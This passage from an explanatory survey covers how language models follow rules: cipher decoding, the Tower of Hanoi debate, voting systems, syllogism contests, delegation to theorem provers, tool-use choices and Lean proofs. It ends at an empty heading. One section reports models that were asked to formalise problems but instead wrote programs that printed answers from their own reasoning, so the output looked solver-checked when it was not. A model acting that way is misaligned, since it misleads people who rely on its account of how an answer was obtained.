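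Tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long series of shuffles, for example, probably requires the extra depth. With written steps, a model can record where the ball is after each shuffle and use only the latest position to work out the next one. The theory concerns what a transformer could do with suitable weights, so it doesn't show that training produces those weights.

### Decoding a shift cipher

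A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number. If A is 0, B is 1 and so on up to Z, which is 25, the rule for a shift of k is

original letter = (coded letter − k) mod 26

Suppose the encoded message is FDW and the shift is 3. F is 5, and 5 − 3 = 2, which is C. D is 3, which becomes 0, or A. W is 22, which becomes 19, or T. The decoded message is CAT. The "mod 26" matters when the subtraction gives a negative number. For example, B is 1, and 1 − 3 = −2, which wraps around to 24, or Y.

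The rule is the same for every shift and every message, so a system that follows it should do equally well on all of them, apart from occasional slips. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and colleagues, reported that early GPT models did not. Their success was negligible except with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts in text from the internet. Tutorials often use 1 and 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The models also decoded likely sentences better than unlikely ones, although the rule is the same for both.

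### Probability, memory and noise

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested how writing out the decoding letter by letter affects models' accuracy. They used seven-letter strings, from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 got nothing right at most shifts without written steps, but writing them out raised its average accuracy to 32%.

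Different ways of decoding would produce different errors. A model that applied the rule exactly would score 100% at every shift. If the model follows the rule but sometimes slips, its accuracy should fall the more places it has to count. It can count either way round the alphabet, so a shift of 25 requires only one place forwards, and 13 should be the hardest. If the model relies on memory, 13 should be easy because it is so common. If the model favours probable outputs, it should do better on real words than on nonsense.

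GPT-4 showed all three influences. Its accuracy fell towards the middle shifts and recovered at the high ones, with a spike at 13. Varying the probability of the answer moved accuracy from 26% to 70%. Each factor had a clear effect in a statistical model that included them all. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

The written steps did not fully determine the final answer either. Prabhakar and colleagues checked whether the letters in GPT-4's written steps were correct and whether its final answer was correct. The table gives the results for 100 strings of each type.

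| Written letters | Final answer | Likely words, shift 4 | Nonsense, shift 4 | Likely words, shift 13 | Nonsense, shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

With a shift of 4, the model gave 53 correct answers for likely words, and 34 of them came after incorrect steps. For example, it might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". This tendency to repair words caused errors with nonsense strings, where 14 of the 21 correct derivations ended in a wrong answer. Repairing a garbled word is sensible if you know that the message is in English, much as belief bias can be sensible in ordinary life. But because the model does this, a correct answer doesn't show that it followed the rule, even when it wrote out a derivation.

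Writing out the steps stopped helping GPT-4 when the prompt told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead. This is good evidence that the written letters helped by becoming part of the model's input, and that the model wasn't doing the same work silently. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so its errors with letters did not come from an inability to subtract.

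### Newer models on the same task

These scores are now out of date, but probability also affected a later model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on a preview version of o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy was 47% on the least likely sentences and 92% on the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. With likely sentences, o1 did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, but with less likely ones it did better at 13, the more common shift. Memory may therefore matter mainly when a problem is hard enough to cause errors.

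Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested later models on all 25 shifts. When asked only to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 405B got 44.2% right and GPT-4o 79.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini got 93.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 98.4% at its highest, so longer reasoning removed most of its remaining errors. But Chen and colleagues used only the most likely group of strings, so we can't tell from their results whether a string's probability still affects accuracy.

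A score can also depend heavily on the prompt. When o3-mini was instructed to choose a strategy first, its accuracy at the highest setting fell to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format, which counted as errors.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Decoding a word takes only a few steps, and a mistake in one letter doesn't affect the next. In the Tower of Hanoi, each step depends on all the earlier ones. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

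The solution is recursive, meaning that it uses the solution to a smaller version of the same puzzle. To move n disks from peg A to peg C:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks from A to B.
2. Move the largest disk from A to C.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from B to C.

With three disks, numbered from the smallest, this gives seven moves: disk 1 to C, 2 to B, 1 to B, 3 to C, 1 to A, 2 to C, 1 to C. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, and M(1) = 1. The solution is

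M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are on the spare peg. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. Adding disks makes the puzzle much longer without making it more complicated, so it is useful for testing whether a system can keep following a procedure.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail this test. They gave models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet four puzzles at increasing sizes. The models did well on small Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero.

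Two other findings seemed to point to a problem with rule-following itself. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, though they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help, even though they then only had to carry it out. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

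Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the experiments mostly measured things other than reasoning, such as limits on answer length. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but some of the models could write only 64,000. Models sometimes stopped early, with a note that this was to avoid a long answer. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy collapsed well below the token limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write.

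Another objection is that the original study included unsolvable cases of the river crossing puzzle and counted them as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They almost always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the procedure in full, but a model can fail to carry out a procedure it can state, as when comparing 9.11 and 9.9. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have recalled it.

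### Replies and a replication

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They replied that output limits can't explain most of the failures, because the models broke a rule long before reaching those limits. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. The models mostly failed river crossings with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

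They also tested whether the random choice of tokens caused the failures, by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token. The model then failed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine. They compared a model that uses a program to a student who uses software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student can work it out.

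That reply is fair if the question is what a model can do by itself, but a user who only needs the puzzle solved is better off asking for the program.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found that each side was partly right. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, to keep each answer short. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

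On solvable river crossings, however, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, so length alone doesn't make a puzzle hard for a model. A simple routine solves these crossings for any number of pairs. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back, so nobody is ever without their own agent. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

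### How errors accumulate

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets n moves right with probability pⁿ. A model that is 99.9% accurate per move has a 77% chance of solving the puzzle with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, but only a 36% chance with ten. To have an even chance with twenty disks, it could make no more than about one error in 1.5 million moves.

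This matters for interpreting the collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. Suppose a model solves the puzzle with seven disks 80% of the time. At the same accuracy per move, it should solve eight disks 64% of the time, nine 41%, ten 17% and eleven 3%. A graph of success against the number of disks would seem to show a sudden breakdown, even though the model's reasoning had not changed.

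A constant error rate doesn't fit all the results, however. At one error in 40 moves, about the rate Shojaee and colleagues report for eight disks, a model would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished them. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. So the error rate per move probably rises with the size of the puzzle.

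### Are the errors independent?

A model's mistakes become part of its input and can affect its later moves. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that illegally put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. It made invalid moves for another 40 steps, then wrote at move 63 that every disk had reached the final peg, though the puzzle requires 127 moves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this tendency of errors to lead to more errors "self-conditioning". The researchers also examined failed attempts at more realistic tasks and estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for AI assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). They caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgment.

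Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, though. The formula pⁿ requires only that each step has probability p of being right when all earlier steps were right. A model's accuracy after an error matters in tasks that allow recovery, but it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run.

Errors can also cluster at particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution strategy and made a separate request for each move, showing only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. They also tested Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most steps caused almost no errors, but once n reached 12, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time at a few "hard steps". GPT-5.2 had steps like this at n = 15. The hard steps differed between models, so the difficulty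 doesn't come only from the puzzle.

An average accuracy per step would hide this. If a model always gets the same one of 168 steps wrong and the rest right, its average accuracy is 99.4%. The formula would give it a 37% chance of getting every step right, but its real chance is zero.

### A million moves without an error

If errors are rare and scattered, repetition can remove them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for each move and repeats it until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, k. It also discards replies with warning signs such as a faulty format, since a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too.

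Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and every wrong vote is for the same wrong move, which is the worst case. The probability that the right move wins is then

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a million moves, so the chance of getting all 1,048,575 right is only 34%. Raising k to 4 increases that chance to 99%. Because reliability grows so quickly with k, Meyerson and colleagues could use fairly small models that weren't trained for long reasoning.

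The short requests probably help too. The right move depends only on the current position, so a long record of earlier moves contains no information the model needs and can mislead it. In Pushkin and Abbé's tests, separate requests generally worked better than letting models write many moves at a time, although GPT-5.2 was an exception on larger puzzles.

MAKER is strong evidence that models can apply a rule correctly a million times. But the researchers had divided the task into steps in advance, and ordinary software passed each new position to the next request and counted the votes. The model made the individual inferences, but it didn't need the discipline a person needs to follow a procedure, because the software managed the sequence of steps.

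The method also depends on the right answer being the most common one. At a hard step in Checkers Jumping, where the model's most common answer is wrong, more votes make the wrong move more certain to win. With n = 12, voting raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to only 16%. Pushkin and Abbé got 56% by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and by including plans that started from the previous position. A model that is consistently wrong about a move in isolation may get it right as part of a longer sequence, so some of the context that MAKER removes can be useful.

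### Applying an unfamiliar grammar

The Tower of Hanoi is famous, and the procedure for it never requires a choice. RELIC, the test by Petty and colleagues, uses rules that a model can't have seen before and leaves it to work out which ones to apply. Each problem consists of a randomly generated grammar and a string of symbols, and the model must decide whether the grammar can produce the string. Here is a tiny example:

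> S → X Y; X → P Q; Y → t3; P → t1; Q → t2

Starting from S, you replace each symbol on the left of an arrow with the symbols on the right. S becomes X Y, then P Q t3, and finally "t1 t2 t3". The grammar produces that string but not "t2 t1 t3", which has the same symbols in a different order. A larger grammar has many rules for the same symbol, so you have to search for a combination that works.

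Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, each with up to about 500 rules of this branching kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. They tested eight models, including OpenAI's from spring 2025. Guessing would give 50%. The best model, o3, got 70.4% right, o4-mini got 59.2% and GPT-4.1 got 53.9%. Several models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to around chance on the largest grammars.

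The decline came with a change of method. A standard procedure for this problem takes steps proportional to the size of the grammar times the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length means eight times as much work. The models' reasoning got longer at first, but it peaked on fairly short strings, at around a tenth of the available tokens, and then shrank. For the three GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify each answer as rule-based or a guess. As strings got longer, the models increasingly stopped trying to derive them and relied on clues such as length. One model correctly rejected a string, but on the grounds that it lacked a symbol that appeared nowhere in the grammar.

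So as the problems grew, the models often stopped applying the rules, in addition to making more slips, although they could describe a sound method and use it on small cases. This failure differs from the noisy rule-following that pⁿ describes, and averaging over more attempts wouldn't fix it.

OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts rose and fell in the same way, and Petty and colleagues infer that these models were also guessing. The inference is plausible but not certain, because some strings can be ruled out in a few steps. For example, if no rule allows a string to begin with its first symbol, a model can reject it without checking the rest. Newer models may follow the rules on much larger grammars. Comparing their token counts with the work a problem requires could help show where they stop following the rules, even when a company doesn't publish the reasoning.

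## Passing the inference to a theorem prover or a program

Ordinary software can search a large grammar or make a million moves accurately. A model that can't do this reliably could translate the problem into a formal language and leave the inference to a theorem prover or other software. If that software works correctly, any mistakes must come from the translation.

A contest in early 2026 tested this idea on syllogisms. In Task 11 of SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, research teams built systems to judge syllogisms by form alone. The organisers supplied 960 labelled English examples. One, slightly shortened, is "Not all canines are fish. No fish are mammals. So all canines are mammals", which is invalid but has a true conclusion. The main test had 191 new English syllogisms, and three other tests added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both. Teams could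 use any method, so we can compare systems that delegated the inference with systems that did everything inside a neural network.

### One syllogism, step by step

A team at Charles University used Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model with 4 billion weights, to formalise the arguments. One of them, in simpler wording, was:

> No computer is a tablet. All tablets are electronic devices. Therefore, some electronic devices are not computers.

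As *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* explains, the model translates each sentence in a separate request. It also sees the names it has already chosen, so that it doesn't use two names for tablets. It writes in LaTeX, a typesetting language that is common in mathematical text, and fixed rules then convert the result into the notation of Prover9, a theorem prover. A correct translation would look like this:

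| Sentence | First-order logic | Prover9's notation |
|---|---|---|
| No computer is a tablet | ∀x (computer(x) → ¬tablet(x)) | all x (computer(x) -> -tablet(x)) |
| All tablets are electronic devices | ∀x (tablet(x) → device(x)) | all x (tablet(x) -> device(x)) |
| Some electronic devices are not computers | ∃x (device(x) ∧ ¬computer(x)) | exists x (device(x) & -computer(x)) |

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃x means "there is at least one x", ¬ means "not", and the arrow means "if... then".

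Prover9 looks for a derivation of the conclusion from the premises, but it also needs to be told that some tablets exist. In modern logic, "all tablets are electronic devices" is true even if there are no tablets. Aristotle's logic, which the contest follows, takes the sentence to imply that there are some, so the system adds that as a premise. A tablet is an electronic device by the second premise, and it isn't a computer, because the first premise rules out anything being both. Since at least one tablet exists, the conclusion follows and the argument is valid.

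The system got this argument wrong because the model mistranslated the conclusion, "A subset of electronic devices is not composed of computers". It wrote noncomputer(x) instead of ¬computer(x). A person would see that the two mean the same thing, but Prover9 treats "noncomputer" as a separate predicate unrelated to "computer", so the conclusion could not be derived.

### What the prover contributes

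The team tested the system on 500 of the labelled examples, then changed one part of the system at a time. The contest's content effect is the average of four accuracy gaps, in percentage points. Two are gaps between plausible and implausible arguments, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. The other two are gaps between valid and invalid arguments, one for plausible arguments and one for implausible ones.

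| Version | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model writes directly in Prover9's notation | 86.0% | 12.2 |
| Model judges the English argument itself | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model formalises the argument, then judges the formulas itself | 79.2% | 20.2 |

Qwen3 4B was evidently better at translation than at inference. It judged formulas even less accurately than English sentences, so the full system's advantage came from the prover, not the notation. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found a similar difference in a network with fewer than a billion weights. It got 93.2% of the test right after training on English arguments, but only 66.5% after training on formulas alone. Formulas make the structure of an argument explicit, but these networks have had far more training on English.

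Familiarity with the notation also affects the translation. When Qwen3 4B had to write formulas directly in Prover9's syntax, 18% of them contained syntax errors, mostly because it mixed in LaTeX commands or added extra parentheses. Letting it use a more familiar notation raised accuracy by about ten points, although the logic was the same.

### Errors that the prover can't catch

The full system made 21 mistakes on the 500 examples, but the team attributes only two of them to clear mistranslations. Ten came from wrong labels. For example, one argument was, in effect, that all animals are flightless and all birds are animals, so all birds are flightless. It is valid but was labeled invalid in the dataset.

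The team attributes the other nine to differences between Aristotelian and modern logic. In one item, the premises are that no birds are fish and that every bird is an animal, and the conclusion is that some animals are birds. If birds exist, this follows from the second premise alone. But a traditional syllogism connects the two terms of its conclusion through a third term that appears only in the premises. Here the term shared by the premises, birds, also appears in the conclusion, so the dataset labels the argument invalid.

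This convention can make a correct answer look like bias. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) describe an argument of this form about bikes, cars and vehicles. Gemini 3 Flash called it valid, and they attribute that answer to the plausibility of the conclusion. But the conclusion does follow under the contest's assumption that bikes exist.

Five of the nine mistakes involved premises such as "It is not true that any flower is a plant". The system interpreted this as "not every flower is a plant", but in the dataset it means "no flower is a plant". The Charles University team treats the wording as ambiguous, but most English speakers would probably read it the second way. If so, these five are ordinary translation errors, and the system made more of them than the team counted.

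Translation errors also cause more mistakes on valid arguments than on invalid ones. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) used a model to identify the terms and type of each sentence, and the solver Z3 to check whether the argument was valid. This combination got 97.6% of the invalid arguments right but only 52.2% of the valid ones. The model had trouble with sentences like "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which it recorded as "no humans are made of glass". An error like this usually breaks the derivation of a valid argument, but is unlikely to create a derivation for an invalid one.

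The Z3 system's content effect was 26.3 on the contest's measure because the system leans towards answering "invalid". Plausibility contributed very little. The system was right on 50.5% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 53.9% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the figures were 98.0% and 97.2%. The system would score about −0.02 on the measure that Bertolazzi and colleagues used, which includes only the effect of plausibility.

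Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by taking a majority vote among five combinations of model and prompt, and using Z3 only when the vote was three to two. Z3's answer replaced the majority's in 30 cases and was correct in 19. In the other 11, Z3 rejected a valid argument. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%.

### Looking up the answer in a table

A program can check a traditional syllogism by looking up its form in a table, without a theorem prover. Each of the three sentences has one of four types ("all", "no", "some" or "some... not"), and the shared term can be arranged in the premises in four ways. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. Muhamad and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each argument in standard sentences about A, B and C, and a short program then looked up the form. The system got every answer right on the main test, while the same model got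 98.4% when it judged the arguments itself. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score with a table of the 24 valid forms.

A correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct translation, though. In an example Muhamad and colleagues use to explain their method, the conclusion "All cats are animals" becomes "All C are B", where C stands for cats and B for felines. The original argument and the mistranslated one are both invalid, so the error doesn't change the verdict.

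The table also covers fewer valid arguments than a prover does. One French argument uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", so its premises are that some dogs are not poodles and that every dog is a dog, and its conclusion is that some dogs are not poodles. Prover9 would have accepted this trivially valid argument, but the program rejected it because it has only two terms.

### Why an unbiased system still shows a content effect

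The contest ranked systems by combining accuracy and content effect (CE) in one score, where ln is the natural logarithm:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

A perfect system scores 100. But the score also penalises bad luck, as the Charles University team showed. Imagine an unbiased system that has a 98% chance of being right on every argument. The test has about 48 arguments of each of the four kinds, so the system makes about one mistake per kind on average, but sometimes none and sometimes two or three. The standard deviation of its measured accuracy on one kind is

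100 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 48) ≈ 2.0 percentage points

The difference between two such measurements has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.9 points. The content effect ignores which accuracy is higher, so differences in opposite directions don't cancel out. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of a difference is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. That gives 2.3 points. Each of the four gaps has this expected size, and so does their average. For accuracy a and N arguments of each kind, the general formula is

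expected CE ≈ 200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

The unbiased system would therefore score about 98 / (1 + ln 3.3), or 45. By the same formula, an unbiased system as accurate as the Charles University one should show a content effect of about 2.0 on 500 examples, and the Charles University system's measured effect was only slightly more, at 2.3. The model that judged the English arguments directly had a content effect of 14.7, far above the 3.7 expected by chance.

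In more extreme examples from the leaderboard, two entries each made a single mistake on the main test and scored 57.7, while another made four mistakes but scored 95.8 because its mistakes were spread evenly over the four kinds of argument. Only four entries on this test had a content effect significantly larger than an unbiased system would show, so small differences in rank are weak evidence of differences in bias.

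### Training a network to do without the prover

Some of the best entries used no solver or table. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained small networks that classify a text instead of writing an answer. A program generated the training arguments from all 256 forms, filled them with related nouns, unrelated nouns or gibberish, and varied the wording. The networks got everything right on three of the four tests, including the one in 12 languages, and got 89.1% on the other, which combined several languages with irrelevant premises.

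The training data seem to have mattered most, at least in English. Shaikh and colleagues also penalised uneven performance across the kinds of argument, but a network trained on the same data without this penalty already scored perfectly on the main test. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, similarly replaced real-world terms with placeholders in training. Their 7-billion-weight model reached 96.3%.

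These networks had learned to judge the arguments correctly whatever filled the places, so in a sense they had learned a rule with variables. But the rule could be very limited, because with only 256 forms, a network could learn the equivalent of the table that Muhamad and colleagues wrote by hand. Such a table doesn't apply to an argument that needs three premises, whereas a theorem prover can use the same rules of inference on any number of premises.

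Some evidence suggests that training can produce broader skills. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2026) reports that models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights generalised much better after meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks from examples, and that they outperformed GPT-4o and o3-mini on a syllogism task. But those larger models are now old, and syllogisms are a small part of logic.

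### Programs and solvers for other problems

By 2023, researchers had tried the same division of labour on many kinds of problem. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) credits PAL ("program-aided language models") with pioneering the approach in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it. If someone has 36 apples, buys 59 and eats 12, the model would have to understand the story well enough to write something like "36 + 59 - 12", and the interpreter would do the arithmetic and return 83.

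LINC, also from 2023, translated premises into first-order logic for a theorem prover, as the Charles University system does. Logic-LM chose a formal language and solver to suit the problem, and had the model revise its translation if the solver failed. Such revision helps with syntax errors, since the solver can't run a malformed formula. It wouldn't help with noncomputer(x), which is well-formed but has the wrong meaning.

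*Formalize, Don't Optimize* points out that success rates for such systems are hard to interpret. They can depend on the solver, on the model's fluency in a particular formal language, or on a test that accepts wrong solutions. The solver may also have contributed nothing to the solution.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. A proper program states these constraints and searches for an arrangement that satisfies them. But a model could work out an answer in its chain of thought and then write a program that just prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3". The output would be correct, but no better guaranteed than the model's own reasoning.

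*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking problems. The models were instructed to formalise each problem and leave the solving to a program. In 85% of the attempts, they still tried out or ruled out particular answers in their written reasoning. This took up 24% of their reasoning tokens. Another language model did most of the labelling and agreed with a human on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

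Usually the program searched for an answer itself, so the duplicated work was merely wasted. But 9% of the programs that ran took at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 programs simply printed it. When the reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 programs that printed it was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. When the reasoning was right, all 26 programs that printed the answer passed, so checking the output can't show whether a program did any inference.

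Independent search didn't always correct the model's mistakes either. Of those 84 programs, 37 gave the same wrong answer as the reasoning, plausibly because the model misread the problem and then formalised its misreading.

Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues reduced it by 97%, without making the programs less accurate, by replacing the values in the problem with placeholders and giving the real values only to the finished program. A model given only placeholders has to write a program that works for any values, so it can't put the answer to one particular case in the code.

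### Knowing when to delegate

A chatbot with a calculator has to decide when to use it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues studied this decision in four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026). They first gave each model every problem ten times without a calculator. If the model made even one mistake on a problem, they counted the calculator as necessary for that model and problem. The table shows the percentage of all problems on which the models then made the wrong choice.

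| Model | Needless calls | Missed calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% |

Llama 3.2 3B failed to use the calculator on about three quarters of the problems for which it needed one. Qwen3-8B failed to use it on only about a quarter of the problems for which it needed one, but it called the calculator for many sums that it could do reliably without it.

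A needless call wastes time and money, while a missed call can lead to a wrong answer. In the multiplication tests of *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a calculator corrected nearly all of four models' wrong answers and almost never spoiled a right one. Always calling it, as two of those models did, is reasonable if calls take little time and money. Mistral's model failed to make most of the calls that would have helped. GPT-5.5, a much more capable model, often called the calculator after reporting that it didn't need it.

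*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one about 20% of the time, and open-source models did so in up to 37.5% of cases.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the models' activations. For arithmetic, a simple probe could often predict whether a model needed the calculator, and another could predict whether the model would call it. But just before the model began its answer, the two probes' directions in the late layers were almost at right angles. In most of the wrong choices, the first probe had correctly predicted whether the model needed the calculator, but the model did not act accordingly. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. "Knowing" may be too strong, because the probe could be responding to something as simple as the number of digits, which would predict difficulty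 even if the model did not assess its own ability.

The probes can be useful whatever they detect. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that instructing models to avoid unnecessary tool calls, or to think first about whether they needed a tool, gave only limited control. On hard tasks, the instructions greatly reduced accuracy for each call they saved. Using a linear prediction from the model's internal state to decide whether to call a tool reduced needless calls and preserved accuracy on those tasks.

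### Should inference belong to the model or the tool?

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati has argued that language models should propose plans and external software should verify them. Gary Marcus has long favoured hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems. An obvious reason to agree with them is that a solver offers a guarantee. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) notes that a model's direct answers lack this guarantee and are hard to verify.

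Another reason is that a formal description is often far shorter than the derivation it leads to. A model can solve the Tower of Hanoi by writing a program of a few lines, whereas writing out the moves itself can mean getting thousands of them right. This advantage should grow with the size of the problem. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* cites several studies in which models that tried to solve scheduling and similar problems directly did sharply worse as the problems grew.

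The advantage is smaller when the description is long. A model translating a hundred-sentence contract has as many chances to make a mistake as one working through a hundred-step derivation, and even a flawless prover can't correct the translation.

Better models also gain less from delegating short arguments. Delegation raised accuracy by almost 12 percentage points for Qwen3 4B but by less than 2 for Gemini 3 Flash, which was already right 98.4% of the time. This result and the networks that Shaikh and colleagues trained are evidence against the claim that neural networks can't learn formal inference at all. The case for tools is stronger for long derivations, where even rare errors add up, and when someone needs to inspect the reasoning afterwards.

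Both approaches still require ordinary knowledge. In the earlier argument about Anne and Stockholm, a prover can use the fact that Stockholm is in Sweden only if the translation includes it. The model has to identify this fact as relevant before any formal inference begins, and it is likely to do so by association.

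## Mathematical proofs written by models and checked by software

Prover9 and Z3 search for a derivation themselves, so the model only has to translate the problem into formal logic. With a proof checker, the model writes the whole proof and the software only verifies it. Checking is much easier than searching because it doesn't require choosing what to try next.

### A proof of four lines

Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The earlier argument about flying penguins looks like this in Lean:

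```
theorem penguins_fly {Animal : Type}
    (Bird Penguin Flies : Animal → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Bird x → Flies x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Penguin x → Bird x) :
    ∀ x, Penguin x → Flies x := by
  intro x hx
  apply h1
  apply h2
  exact hx
```

Everything before ":=" states the theorem and names its premises h1 and h2. The last four lines are the proof, and each is a command called a tactic. The first introduces an arbitrary animal x and the assumption, named hx, that x is a penguin. The goal is now to show that x flies. "apply h1" reduces this goal to showing that x is a bird, and "apply h2" reduces that to showing that x is a penguin. "exact hx" completes the proof by supplying the assumption hx.

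From the tactics, Lean builds a single expression called a proof term:

fun x hx => h1 x (h2 x hx)

Read from the inside out, the proof uses h2 to get from "x is a penguin" to "x is a bird", then h1 to get from "x is a bird" to "x flies". A small program called the kernel checks that the parts fit together. It checks only their form, so the proof would still work if you replaced "Penguin" with "Teapot" throughout.

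In the invalid argument about sparrows, h1 would lead to "x has lungs", but the goal would be "x is a bird", so "apply h1" would cause an error. One failed attempt doesn't prove that an argument is invalid, but you could prove it's invalid in Lean with a counterexample, such as the one about cats.

The kernel checks each proof the same way, no matter what suggested the steps. A language model might write "apply h1" only because those words often follow "intro x hx", and the proof would still be valid. So a checked proof is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but weak evidence about how the model found the proof.

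### How AlphaProof works

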